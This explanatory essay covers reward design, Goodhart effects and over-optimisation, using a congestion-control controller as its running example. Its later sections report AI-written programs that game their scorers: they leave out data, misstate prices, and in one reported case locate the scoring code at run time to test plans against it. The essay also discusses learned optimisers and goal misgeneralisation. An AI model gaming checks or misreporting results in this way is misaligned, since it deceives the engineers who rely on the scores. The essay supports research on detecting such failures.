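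When actions have lasting effects, the designer needs a method that plans ahead, such as value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best state that can follow, until the values settle. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) applied value iteration to rewards that 30 experienced practitioners had written for Hungry-Thirsty, to check whether the best policy under each reward kept hunger away as well as the best policy under the task's own measure. For 53% of the practitioners, the policy from their reward did worse in at least one grid layout.

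One practitioner gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under these sensible-looking numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever.

A rough calculation shows why. If the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller grid, a lucky trip earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, earns 1 on each of about ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and loses 1 on each of the nine steps back. That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and never eats earns close to 0.3 per step.

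The practitioner had judged each state separately, as 83% of the practitioners did, without adding up what a whole run would earn. The same mistake is easy to make with a sender. An interval with low delay is better than one with high delay, but knowing that isn't enough to predict what a policy would do to collect as many low-delay intervals as possible.

The share of rewards that passed also depended on the layout, falling from 83% with food and water in adjacent corners to 47% with them in opposite corners. A designer should therefore compute the optimum under the hardest conditions the controller will face, such as a tiny buffer or a very fast link. The toy model must also include whatever the reward might exploit. If it has only one sender, for example, the designer can't discover that the best policy is to crowd out a competitor.

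### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer may want to know whether two reward formulas reward the same behaviour. Comparing their values directly doesn't work, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the values but not the best policy. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance removes these differences in two stages.

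The first stage cancels any shaping. It replaces the reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for moving from state *s* to *s*′ by action *a* with

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)]

where E is an average over states *S* and *S*′ and actions *A* drawn at random. If a shaping term raises the reward for reaching *s*′, the average subtracts the same amount. The second stage applies both adjusted rewards to a sample of moves and computes their correlation:

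distance = √((1 − correlation)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The measured distance between two rewards depends heavily on the sample. Suppose a designer trusts Aurora's formula on the toy link that carries 100 packets per second, and measures how far minus loss is from it. Both rewards depend only on the load the sender moves to, so the first stage just subtracts an average. If the sample is loads of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which existing senders already produce, the distance is 0.06 and minus loss looks like an excellent substitute. With loads of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, the distance is 0.77, slightly larger than for unrelated rewards.

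Gleave and colleagues deliberately built a similar trap, a maze-task reward called "Mirage". It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal has no reason to go there. Measured on samples from random exploration, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, closer than a learned reward that trained good policies. But policies trained on Mirage scored −30 on the true reward, against −5 for policies trained on the true reward itself. Measured on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the distance was 0.40, which revealed the problem.

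A small distance guarantees a limit on the loss, but the limit is loose. The best policy under one reward loses at most 16*K*‖*R*‖ × distance/(1 − γ) when judged by the other, where ‖*R*‖ is the typical size of the reward and *K* increases as the sample covers the behavior of the two best policies less well. Even when *K* is 1, its minimum, a distance of 0.06 allows a loss about as large as the total from earning the typical reward in every interval.

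In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) criticise EPIC because it doesn't bound the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Their own distances do, and they also account for which moves are possible in the system. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one of these distances correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. But that distance can be hard to estimate from samples. In a robot-arm task, the estimate was 0.90 for two rewards whose true distance was 0, although the estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order.

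*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a different problem with rewards learned from data. EPIC's first stage applies these rewards to moves outside their training data, where their values may be inaccurate.

These distances compare one reward with another, so they can show that a reward is good only if the designer already trusts the other one. Designers seldom have such a reference outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards from different methods, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be right. That would not have helped with the published driving rewards, most of which shared the same fault. A more modest use of the distances is to compare a reward before and after an edit, to check whether a change meant to speed up learning has also changed the goal.

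### Tuning by trial and error

Most practitioners write a reward, train a policy, look at the result, adjust the reward and repeat. In Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. This catches obvious failures, but it tests the reward together with one training algorithm and its settings, so the designer may end up with a reward that works only with that algorithm and those settings.

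To test how much a reward's ranking depends on the training setup, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry-Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again, the agreement between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 107 rewards and four training algorithms, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to a score of 232,055 with one algorithm and a score of 107 with another.

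The 30 practitioners had the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Nearly all the practitioners (97%) also added hints to the reward, although the available algorithms could learn without any. These results come from a single grid world, so the size of the effect may differ for network controllers. Still, a team that has tuned Aurora's weights for one discount factor has little reason to assume those weights will suit another.

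Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. Designers can then tune the second freely and judge every policy by the first.

Language models now automate much of reward design by writing rewards as code and revising them after each round of training. One such system, CARD, keeps runs from earlier rounds and, before training on a new reward, tests whether it ranks the successful runs above the failures. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for such systems and found that only four clearly helped. The search is also only as good as the measure that guides it. Nine of the trained humanoid policies scored at least 75% on the walking and crawling rewards, but the two human raters, both from the research team, judged all nine unnatural.

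### Behaviour nobody wrote down

A list of test runs covers only the cases its author thought of. In the same experiments, a robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the task's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Someone writing test runs for this task would probably include a robot that misses the itch, but might not think of one that finds the itch and presses too hard.

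A program can search for some of the missing cases. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that looks for environments likely to expose flaws in a driving reward and shows them to the designer. In simulated tests, it led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward led the automated car to crash. The search still depends on a simulator that contains the relevant road.

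Each of the four senders in the scoring example holds a constant load and has the link to itself. Adding more constant loads would make the score more precise, but it would not show what reward a sender would get for transmitting in bursts to make Cubic back off.

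## Why harder optimisation can undo a good correlation

A proxy can track the objective closely on a limited set of runs and still fail in training, because training searches a far larger set of policies for those with the highest proxy reward. Whether the correlation holds for those policies depends on why they score so well.

### Selection with an imperfect measure

Suppose a designer draws candidate policies at random, and the proxy and the objective are jointly normal across them with correlation *r*. If the designer measures both in standard deviations from their averages, a candidate with proxy score *z* has an expected objective score of *rz*.

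With *r* = 0.8, a candidate 3 standard deviations above average on the proxy averages 2.4 above on the objective, 0.6 less than its proxy score. But a candidate at 4 on the proxy averages 3.2 on the objective, so it is still the better choice. As long as *r* is positive, a higher proxy score means a higher expected objective.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this shortfall regressional Goodhart and gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. It describes this form of Goodhart's law as the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows the correlation can predict the shortfall.

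The correlation shrinks among the candidates with the highest proxy scores. In the example, it is only 0.38 within the top 1%, because their proxy scores are so similar. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this correlation tends to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. A designer who looked only at the top candidates might conclude that the proxy had stopped working, even though the expected objective was still rising.

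An imperfect correlation therefore explains why optimisation improves the objective less than the proxy score suggests, but for the objective to fall, something else has to go wrong.

### A different cause of high scores

The highest scores may have a different cause from ordinary good scores. *Embedded Agency* calls it extremal Goodhart when optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. For example, the idle sender in the toy queue scores best on packet loss.

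The new cause can be very rare and still decide the result. Take the same candidates with *r* = 0.8, but let one in 1,000 trigger a fault in the scoring program that gives it a score of 10, whatever its quality. The correlation across all candidates is still 0.76. The designer tries some number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, choosing at random if there is a tie:

| Candidates tried | Expected objective without the fault | Expected objective with the fault |
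|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 3.08 | 0.00 |

With 10,000 candidates, about ten trigger the fault, and the designer picks one of them at random, which is no better than picking any candidate at random. A test on 100 candidates would probably have missed the fault, because a sample that small has a 90% chance of containing no faulty score.

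### Heavy-tailed error

The scoring fault is an extreme case of heavy-tailed error. If the proxy equals the objective plus an error, the effect of harder optimisation depends on how often very large errors occur. Errors of ten standard deviations practically never happen under a normal distribution, but under a power law they are just frequent enough, though still rare, to fill the top places in a long ranking.

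El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several cases in which the error is independent of the goal. When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, stricter selection raises the expected goal up to a point and then has no further effect. When the error follows a power law, the expected goal rises at first and then falls back to what it would be without selection. In one of their examples, this happens even though the correlation between the measure and the goal is above 0.9999.

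The reason is that a poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to clear the same bar. With exponential error, candidates overshoot a high bar by the same average amount, however large an error they needed. With power-law error, the overshoot grows with the error needed. For a high bar *m*, the average score of a candidate with goal *g* that clears it is

*m* + (*m* − *g*)/(β − 2)

where β sets how quickly large errors become rare. A lower *g* gives a higher average score, so among the candidates above the bar, the worse ones tend to rank higher. As a rough guide for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even with a correlation of 0.99, it can be counterproductive to select more strictly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

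*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for broader classes of error. If the error is independent of the objective and has a heavy enough tail compared with it, selecting for ever higher proxy scores brings the expected objective back to its original average. If the error's tail is light enough and the objective has no upper limit, the expected objective keeps rising.

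In these results, independent error makes the selection useless but does not leave the designer worse off than at the start. The designer can end up worse off when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst outcomes have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. But Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error have light tails.

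El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. The measure underestimated how far the user's tastes would drift toward whatever the system had already shown. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting for the goal scored 56,539 on the goal, but the setting that did best on the measure scored only 986. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real recommenders.

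### A neglected quantity that needs the same resource

Optimisation can also do harm without any faulty scores or extreme errors. Suppose a video call may use 1,000 kilobits per second, its quality is ln(picture rate) + ln(sound rate), and the proxy counts only the picture rate:

| Picture rate | Sound rate | Unused | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | 650 | 9.6 |
| 950 | 50 | 0 | 10.8 |
| 990 | 10 | 0 | 9.2 |
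| 999 | 1 | 0 | 6.9 |

While there is unused capacity, a higher proxy score means a better call. Once that capacity runs out, every extra kilobit for the picture is one less for the sound. Raising the proxy by the last 5% makes the call much worse than it was at the start. In the two-sender example, B likewise uses spare capacity first and then takes A's.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a general result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a proxy can push the true reward arbitrarily low if the proxy leaves out some of the features that matter. The result assumes that each feature brings diminishing benefits as it grows, and that increasing it takes away more and more of the others. Both assumptions are plausible for a shared link, where the last packets a sender gains do little for its own user and may cause someone else's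 call to fail.

### Why almost no proxy is safe for every policy

Skalse and colleagues asked whether any proxy is safe however hard someone optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, because switching policies can then raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their main theorem shows that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total.

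The proof relies on the fact that total reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

*J*(π) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) × *F*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *F*(*s*, *a*) is the discounted number of times the policy π does so. For a small example, let a sender choose between three loads in each interval:

| | Light load | Medium load | Overload |
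|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 8 | 10 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the three loads in the same order. But a sender that picks medium load or overload with equal probability averages 5 on both rewards. Switching from this sender to one that always uses a light load raises the proxy reward from 5 to 8 and lowers the true reward from 5 to 4.

Each policy in the example is a point in a triangle, positioned by the share of time it spends at each load. Because reward is linear in these shares, policies with equal true reward lie on a straight line, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. Unless the two sets of lines are parallel, moving in some direction from any point inside the triangle raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If every mixture is allowed, a policy always exists a short way along that direction. The same argument applies with more states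 and actions, where the lines become flat surfaces in a higher-dimensional space.

Considering only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because these sets still contain policies in every direction. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies that don't all behave identically, the true reward always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. In the example, the proxy is safe if the sender must pick one load and keep to it.

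This standard is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference in true reward is tiny or training would never find either policy. The definition also counts harmless cases, where a policy with a low proxy score would have earned a very high true reward. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. The theorem therefore rules out a blanket guarantee but doesn't show how often or how badly training goes wrong.

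### Nine proxies and stronger optimisers

Pan and colleagues tested this with four simulators: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on the nine faulty proxies mentioned earlier and made the neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. For five of the proxies, the true reward was lower with larger networks, and in four of these cases the drop was sudden.

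| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health cost too small | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
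| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival with little shooting instead of points | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic simulation, the policy controls some of the cars that join a highway from an on-ramp. The true reward depends on journey times, but the proxy uses average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed went up because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, but average journey time also went up because the people on the ramp never completed their journeys.

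In the COVID simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also includes a penalty for the political damage of imposing restrictions when few infections are visible.

The insulin result depends on whose objective is treated as the true one. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues judged the result from the perspective of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits would have. A patient who could afford the extra insulin might well prefer the larger network.

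One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. But some policies exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

The count of five depends on how the optimiser is made stronger. Pan and colleagues list the other Riverraid proxy, which gives too little weight to smooth movement, as harmless when the network grows. But when they trained for longer instead, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the traffic simulator, letting the policy choose its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

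In most cases the proxy and the true reward had a clear positive correlation, even late in training. The average-speed proxy was the exception, with a negative correlation, so the cars on the ramp are a poor example of harder optimisation undoing a good correlation. Pan and colleagues computed each correlation from 30 runs of a single policy, so it doesn't show what happens when the policy changes, and the correlation between individual patients in the breast cancer trials has the same limitation.

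The sudden drops are a practical problem because they are hard to predict from results on smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change automatically, with mixed success, which a later section covers.

### Over-optimised reward models

The most detailed measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and use its output as the proxy. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied over-optimisation using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised against those proxies and tracked the gold score.

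*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold score first rose in proportion to √*K* and then declined. *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. If the new policy picks the best of *N* responses from the base policy, *K* is about ln *N* − 1 for large *N*. The rise fits the simple account of selection, because the best of *N* normally distributed candidates is then roughly √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average.

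Aouad and colleagues asked how the gain depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, *M* is the number of comparisons in the data, and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. More data raises it only slowly. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by 37%.

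They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used each proxy to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any level of selection. For the smallest proxy, these peak scores were very close to linear in √(ln *M*) (R² = 0.992). A linear fit in ln *M* was almost as good (0.990), so the exact form is less certain than the general pattern of quickly diminishing returns.

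The formula explains why the gain levels off but not why it then falls. Kwa and colleagues' results suggest a reason. In two open reward models, they found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the true reward should keep rising. Since Gao and colleagues measured a decline, at least one of these conditions probably fails, and Kwa and colleagues think independence is the doubtful one. For example, a reward model might overrate long, confident answers that are wrong, so its errors would depend on quality. However, the two studies looked at different reward models, and both Gao's and Aouad's gold scores come from a model, not people.

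### Programs that game a simulator's score

Language models can also write a controller's code. In a typical search, a model proposes programs, a simulator scores them, and the model then tries to improve the best ones. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies such searches to ten computer-systems tasks. For congestion control in a data centre, an hour-long search costing at most $15 found code with 49% shorter queues and similar throughput. *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a larger project that optimises 31 functions in one implementation of BBR.

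The simulator's score is a proxy, and these searches optimise it hard. Cheng and colleagues' main examples of gamed scores come from tasks other than congestion control. One program had to spread the parts of a language model, called experts, evenly over processors, and it achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. Another program cut the cost of copying data between clouds by 90% by leaving some of the data out. Such tricks were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite the whole file instead of making limited edits. This fits Skalse and colleagues' theorem, because a wider choice of programs leaves more room for the score and the goal to diverge.

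Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how often this happens. They re-examined 600 searches by the model GPT-5 mini, each with 200 rounds, and checked whether the best program from each search did its job:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Searches whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering database transactions | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
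| Copying data between clouds | A plan that sends nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Copying data between clouds | A plan that misstates its price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Two geometry problems | No invalid solutions | 0 of 240 |

Only 2.5% of the transaction searches ended in a gamed score, but engineers usually run many searches and keep the best result. If each search has an independent 2.5% chance of ending in a gamed score, the best of 40 results is gamed 64% of the time. One search method appeared to beat simple repeated sampling by a factor of 5.06 on this task, but the factor fell to 1.02 after Oved and colleagues removed the gamed results.

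A fake can also take over a single search, because the search keeps editing its highest-scoring programs. In the worst case, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same trick. The risk also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no fake schedules in 118 searches, though three of its data-copying plans misstated their price.

Stronger models may find more of these tricks. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, had two OpenAI models write programs that pack 26 circles into a square. A checker flagged 7.8% to 16.6% of the stronger model's programs as attempts to game the score, and none of the weaker model's. The weaker model wrote fewer programs, about 90 to 100 per run, but at the stronger model's rate the checker would have flagged at least seven of them. The evidence is thin because the study covered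 one task with two runs per setting, and the weaker model also served as the checker.

Without the checker, the stronger model reached scores above 10 billion, although the best valid packing scores about 2.636. This is an example of heavy-tailed error, since one such program outranks any number of valid ones. Oved and colleagues also used circle packing as one of their two geometry problems, but they found no gamed scores there because their scorer verifies each solution. Whether scores are gamed therefore depends at least as much on the scorer as on the strength of the model.

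Other teams have found similar failures:

- *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote data-copying programs that located the scoring code while running and used it to try out plans. Genuine programs reached about 0.01 and gamed ones typically more than 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This would also discard a real breakthrough.
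- In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs had to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. The scorer didn't check that they kept to the budget, and two searches produced gamed scores.
- *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for software that helps a model write secure code. The score on the 30 tasks used in the search rose from 46.7 to a perfect 100, but none of the gain in security carried over to other tasks.

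A simulator can also favour the wrong design when no program is gaming it. An error that adds the same amount to every design's score leaves the ranking unchanged, but an error that affects some designs more than others can reverse it. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language models can tell these two kinds of error apart, using 29 pairs of problems and an altered simulator of language-model servers. In each pair, the altered simulator recommended the same design for both problems but was right about only one, so always trusting it would score 50%. GPT-6 Sol scored 66%, and most of the other models also stayed closer to 50% than to the nearly perfect scores they reached with the unaltered simulator. Only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came close to those scores.

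## How training conditions decide which behaviour is learned

Even a perfectly accurate simulator scores a policy only on the links it simulates. Training makes an action more likely if it led to better rewards than expected on those links, so rewards on other links have no effect. If two reward formulas give the same number in every training interval, they produce the same updates to the neural network and the same policy, even if they differ elsewhere.

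### Rewards that training cannot tell apart

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns 1 point for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. Rewarding it for reaching anything red would have given the same training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the program might go to either, and the training rewards don't determine which.

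Lost packets can create the same ambiguity for a sender. Suppose every training link has a large buffer and no random loss, so packets are lost only when the buffer is full. One designer penalises all lost packets, while another penalises only those the buffer drops, which a simulator can count separately. The two penalties are equal in every interval, so if both designers use the same random seed, they get identical controllers.

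The network might learn either of two rules that earn the same reward in training. "Slow down at any loss" lowers the rate after every interval with a missing packet. "Slow down at congestion" lowers it only if packets are missing and the delay ratio is above 1.2. On a link that carries 300 packets per second, a full 600-packet buffer adds two seconds of delay, so the delay ratio is high whenever packets go missing. Both rules therefore lower the rate after the same intervals.

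Suppose the same link now loses 1% of packets at random, and monitor intervals last half a second. Each rule raises the rate by 2.5% or divides it by 1.025, Aurora's largest steps. "Slow down at any loss" hovers around the rate at which an interval has a 50% chance of containing a loss. That is 69 packets per interval, or 138 per second (46% of capacity). With 5% random loss, it falls to about 27 packets per second (9% of capacity). "Slow down at congestion" stays close to 300 packets per second in both cases, because it doesn't respond to losses while the queue is short.

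Training on links with tiny buffers would also separate the rules, but in the other direction. A full 2-packet buffer adds only 7 milliseconds to a 50-millisecond path, so the delay ratio stays at 1.13 and a controller following the "slow down at congestion" rule keeps speeding up while the buffer drops packets.

When the training links don't distinguish between two rules, which one the network learns depends on things like its starting weights and how easily it can represent each rule. Hubinger and colleagues note that neural networks tend to fit simple functions. "Slow down at any loss" needs only one of Aurora's three statistics and the other rule needs two, so training might well favour "Slow down at any loss", even though it is the worse rule.

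This case is hypothetical for Aurora, because its training links had up to 5% random loss. But Aurora trained alone on each link, so a penalty on all senders' losses would have produced the same policy as the penalty on its own losses.

### Same reward, different controllers

In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) show that a good training score can leave much of a controller's behaviour undetermined. They trained more than 100 copies of Aurora in the same environment and picked 16 that earned a high average reward over 40,000 episodes. They tested these on links with small buffers, where the sender could start at up to eight times the link's capacity, compared with at most 1.5 times in training.

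Nine of the 16 copies failed, although all had the same reward and differed only through chance elements of training, such as their starting weights. Amir and colleagues judged the copies by Aurora's reward in both settings, so the nine that failed scored badly on the proxy itself. Their failure is therefore a different problem from reward hacking, and a better reward formula would not necessarily have prevented it.

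Amir and colleagues also found a way to pick out the failures without measuring rewards on the new links. For each pair of copies, a verification program searches the whole range of new inputs for the one where their outputs differ most. The method then repeatedly discards the quarter of the copies whose outputs differ most from the rest. It removed all nine failures and kept three of the seven good copies.

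The method relies on correct decisions resembling each other while mistakes vary. This is plausible when the mistakes are random. But if most copies had learned "slow down at any loss", they would make the same mistake, and the method might discard the few that had learned the better rule.

### Aurora outside its training range

Jay and colleagues tested the original Aurora on an emulated network, which sends real packets through Linux networking software. The link had a capacity of 30 megabits per second, a delay of 30 milliseconds, a 1,000-packet buffer and no random loss, except when they were varying one of these values. This standard link had five times the capacity of the fastest training link, and its delay was shorter than any in training.

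| Condition | Training | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (megabits per second) | 1.2 to 6 | 1 to 128 | Nearly full use, with delay far below Cubic's |
| Delay (milliseconds) | 50 to 500 | 1 to 512 | Poor at 1 millisecond |
| Buffer (packets) | 2 to 2,981 | 1 to 10,000 | Throughput similar to PCC-Vivace's and above Cubic's |
| Random loss | 0 to 5% | Up to 8% | Near-capacity throughput at higher loss than Cubic or PCC-Vivace |
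| Capacity over time | Fixed | New value between 16 and 32 megabits per second every 5 seconds | Throughput close to BBR's, with less delay |

Jay and colleagues trace the poor result at 1 millisecond to the emulator, which adds about a millisecond of processing noise that the training simulator didn't have. An extra millisecond raises the delay ratio to only 1.02 on a 50-millisecond path, but to 2 on a 1-millisecond path, and in training a ratio of 2 always meant a long queue. Aurora therefore probably mistakes the noise for congestion. The same relative measure probably helped it on fast links, where training on absolute speeds would have been of little use.

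Good results at 128 megabits per second don't necessarily mean that Aurora was maximising its reward there. Compare two senders under Aurora's formula, each alone on a link with a 1,000-packet buffer. The careful one uses 99% of the capacity and creates no queue. The other sends 25% too much, which keeps the buffer full and loses 20% of its packets. The table leaves out the link's fixed delay, which lowers both scores equally:

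| Link | Careful sender | Overloading sender |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 megabits per second | 2,970 | −733 |
| 128 megabits per second | 105,600 | 106,173 |

As in the toy queue, overload scores higher than a 1% shortfall under the formula only on the fast link. Aurora kept delay low at every speed, so it behaved like the careful sender even where overload would have scored higher.

Jay and colleagues did not make this comparison, which is an inference from the formula. It is also limited, because a sender that used exactly 100% of the capacity with no queue would score higher than both of these on either link, and Aurora may have come close to that. Still, Aurora's behaviour looks more like a rule learned on slow links and carried over to fast ones than like a fresh attempt to maximise the formula. Its inputs don't include the link's speed, so it could hardly have done otherwise. Here the carried-over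 rule probably served users better than maximising the formula would have.

### Does a trained policy have a goal?

Researchers disagree about whether a trained policy tries to maximise anything. Their answers lead to different expectations about unfamiliar links.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A sender would be one if its network predicted the results of several sending rates and chose the best. Training might produce such a network without anyone intending it. Its internal objective could match the reward on the training links but differ on other links, where the sender would competently pursue the wrong objective.

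Their best argument is that search copes well with variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training can apply *P* bits in total, and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Building a network that can apply *x* bits of its own search costs *f*(*x*), and training spreads the remainder over the *N* situations. Each situation then receives

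(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

If each bit of search takes 50 bits to build, raising *x* by 1 adds 1 and subtracts 50/*N*, where *N* is the number of kinds of situation. Building search therefore gives a net gain when *N* is greater than 50.

This argument gives little reason to expect a search in Aurora. Relative measures let one rule work on most of its links, so *N* is small. Hubinger and colleagues also think that optimisers are more likely in large networks and in networks with memory, but Aurora is tiny and receives only the last few intervals. In 2019 they expected the problem mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

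*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward is better understood as something that strengthens habits. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot might later work out what the button does, but training has never strengthened a decision to press it, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would do so. Selecting policies for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as redness in the maze example.

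Turner's argument is strong for Aurora. The essay concerns training methods such as proximal policy optimisation, which Aurora uses, and Aurora's network never receives the reward as an input. The argument also fits the results on fast links. It is weaker as a general rule, because training that strengthens useful computations could eventually produce a search procedure of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe. Turner accepts that some agents may come to value reward to a limited extent, and leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model already trained on text.

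Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues something that merely coincided with the reward in training. This definition leaves open what goes on inside the network. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a program was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level. It also gives a related medical example, in which a program meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

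Researchers can test this account by changing the environment and watching what the policy does. But the account needs a clear difference between competence and failure, and a sender's behaviour may not show one. If a sender slows down at any loss and uses 46% of a lossy link's capacity, it could be competently avoiding loss or trying and failing to fill the link.

### Telling the accounts apart in a small controller

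Behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether a controller is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because their definition concerns its internal structure. This network has only 48 hidden units, so researchers could examine that structure directly, looking for units that predict what would happen at sending rates other than the one the network chooses. If the network contains no such predictions, it has no alternatives to search through.

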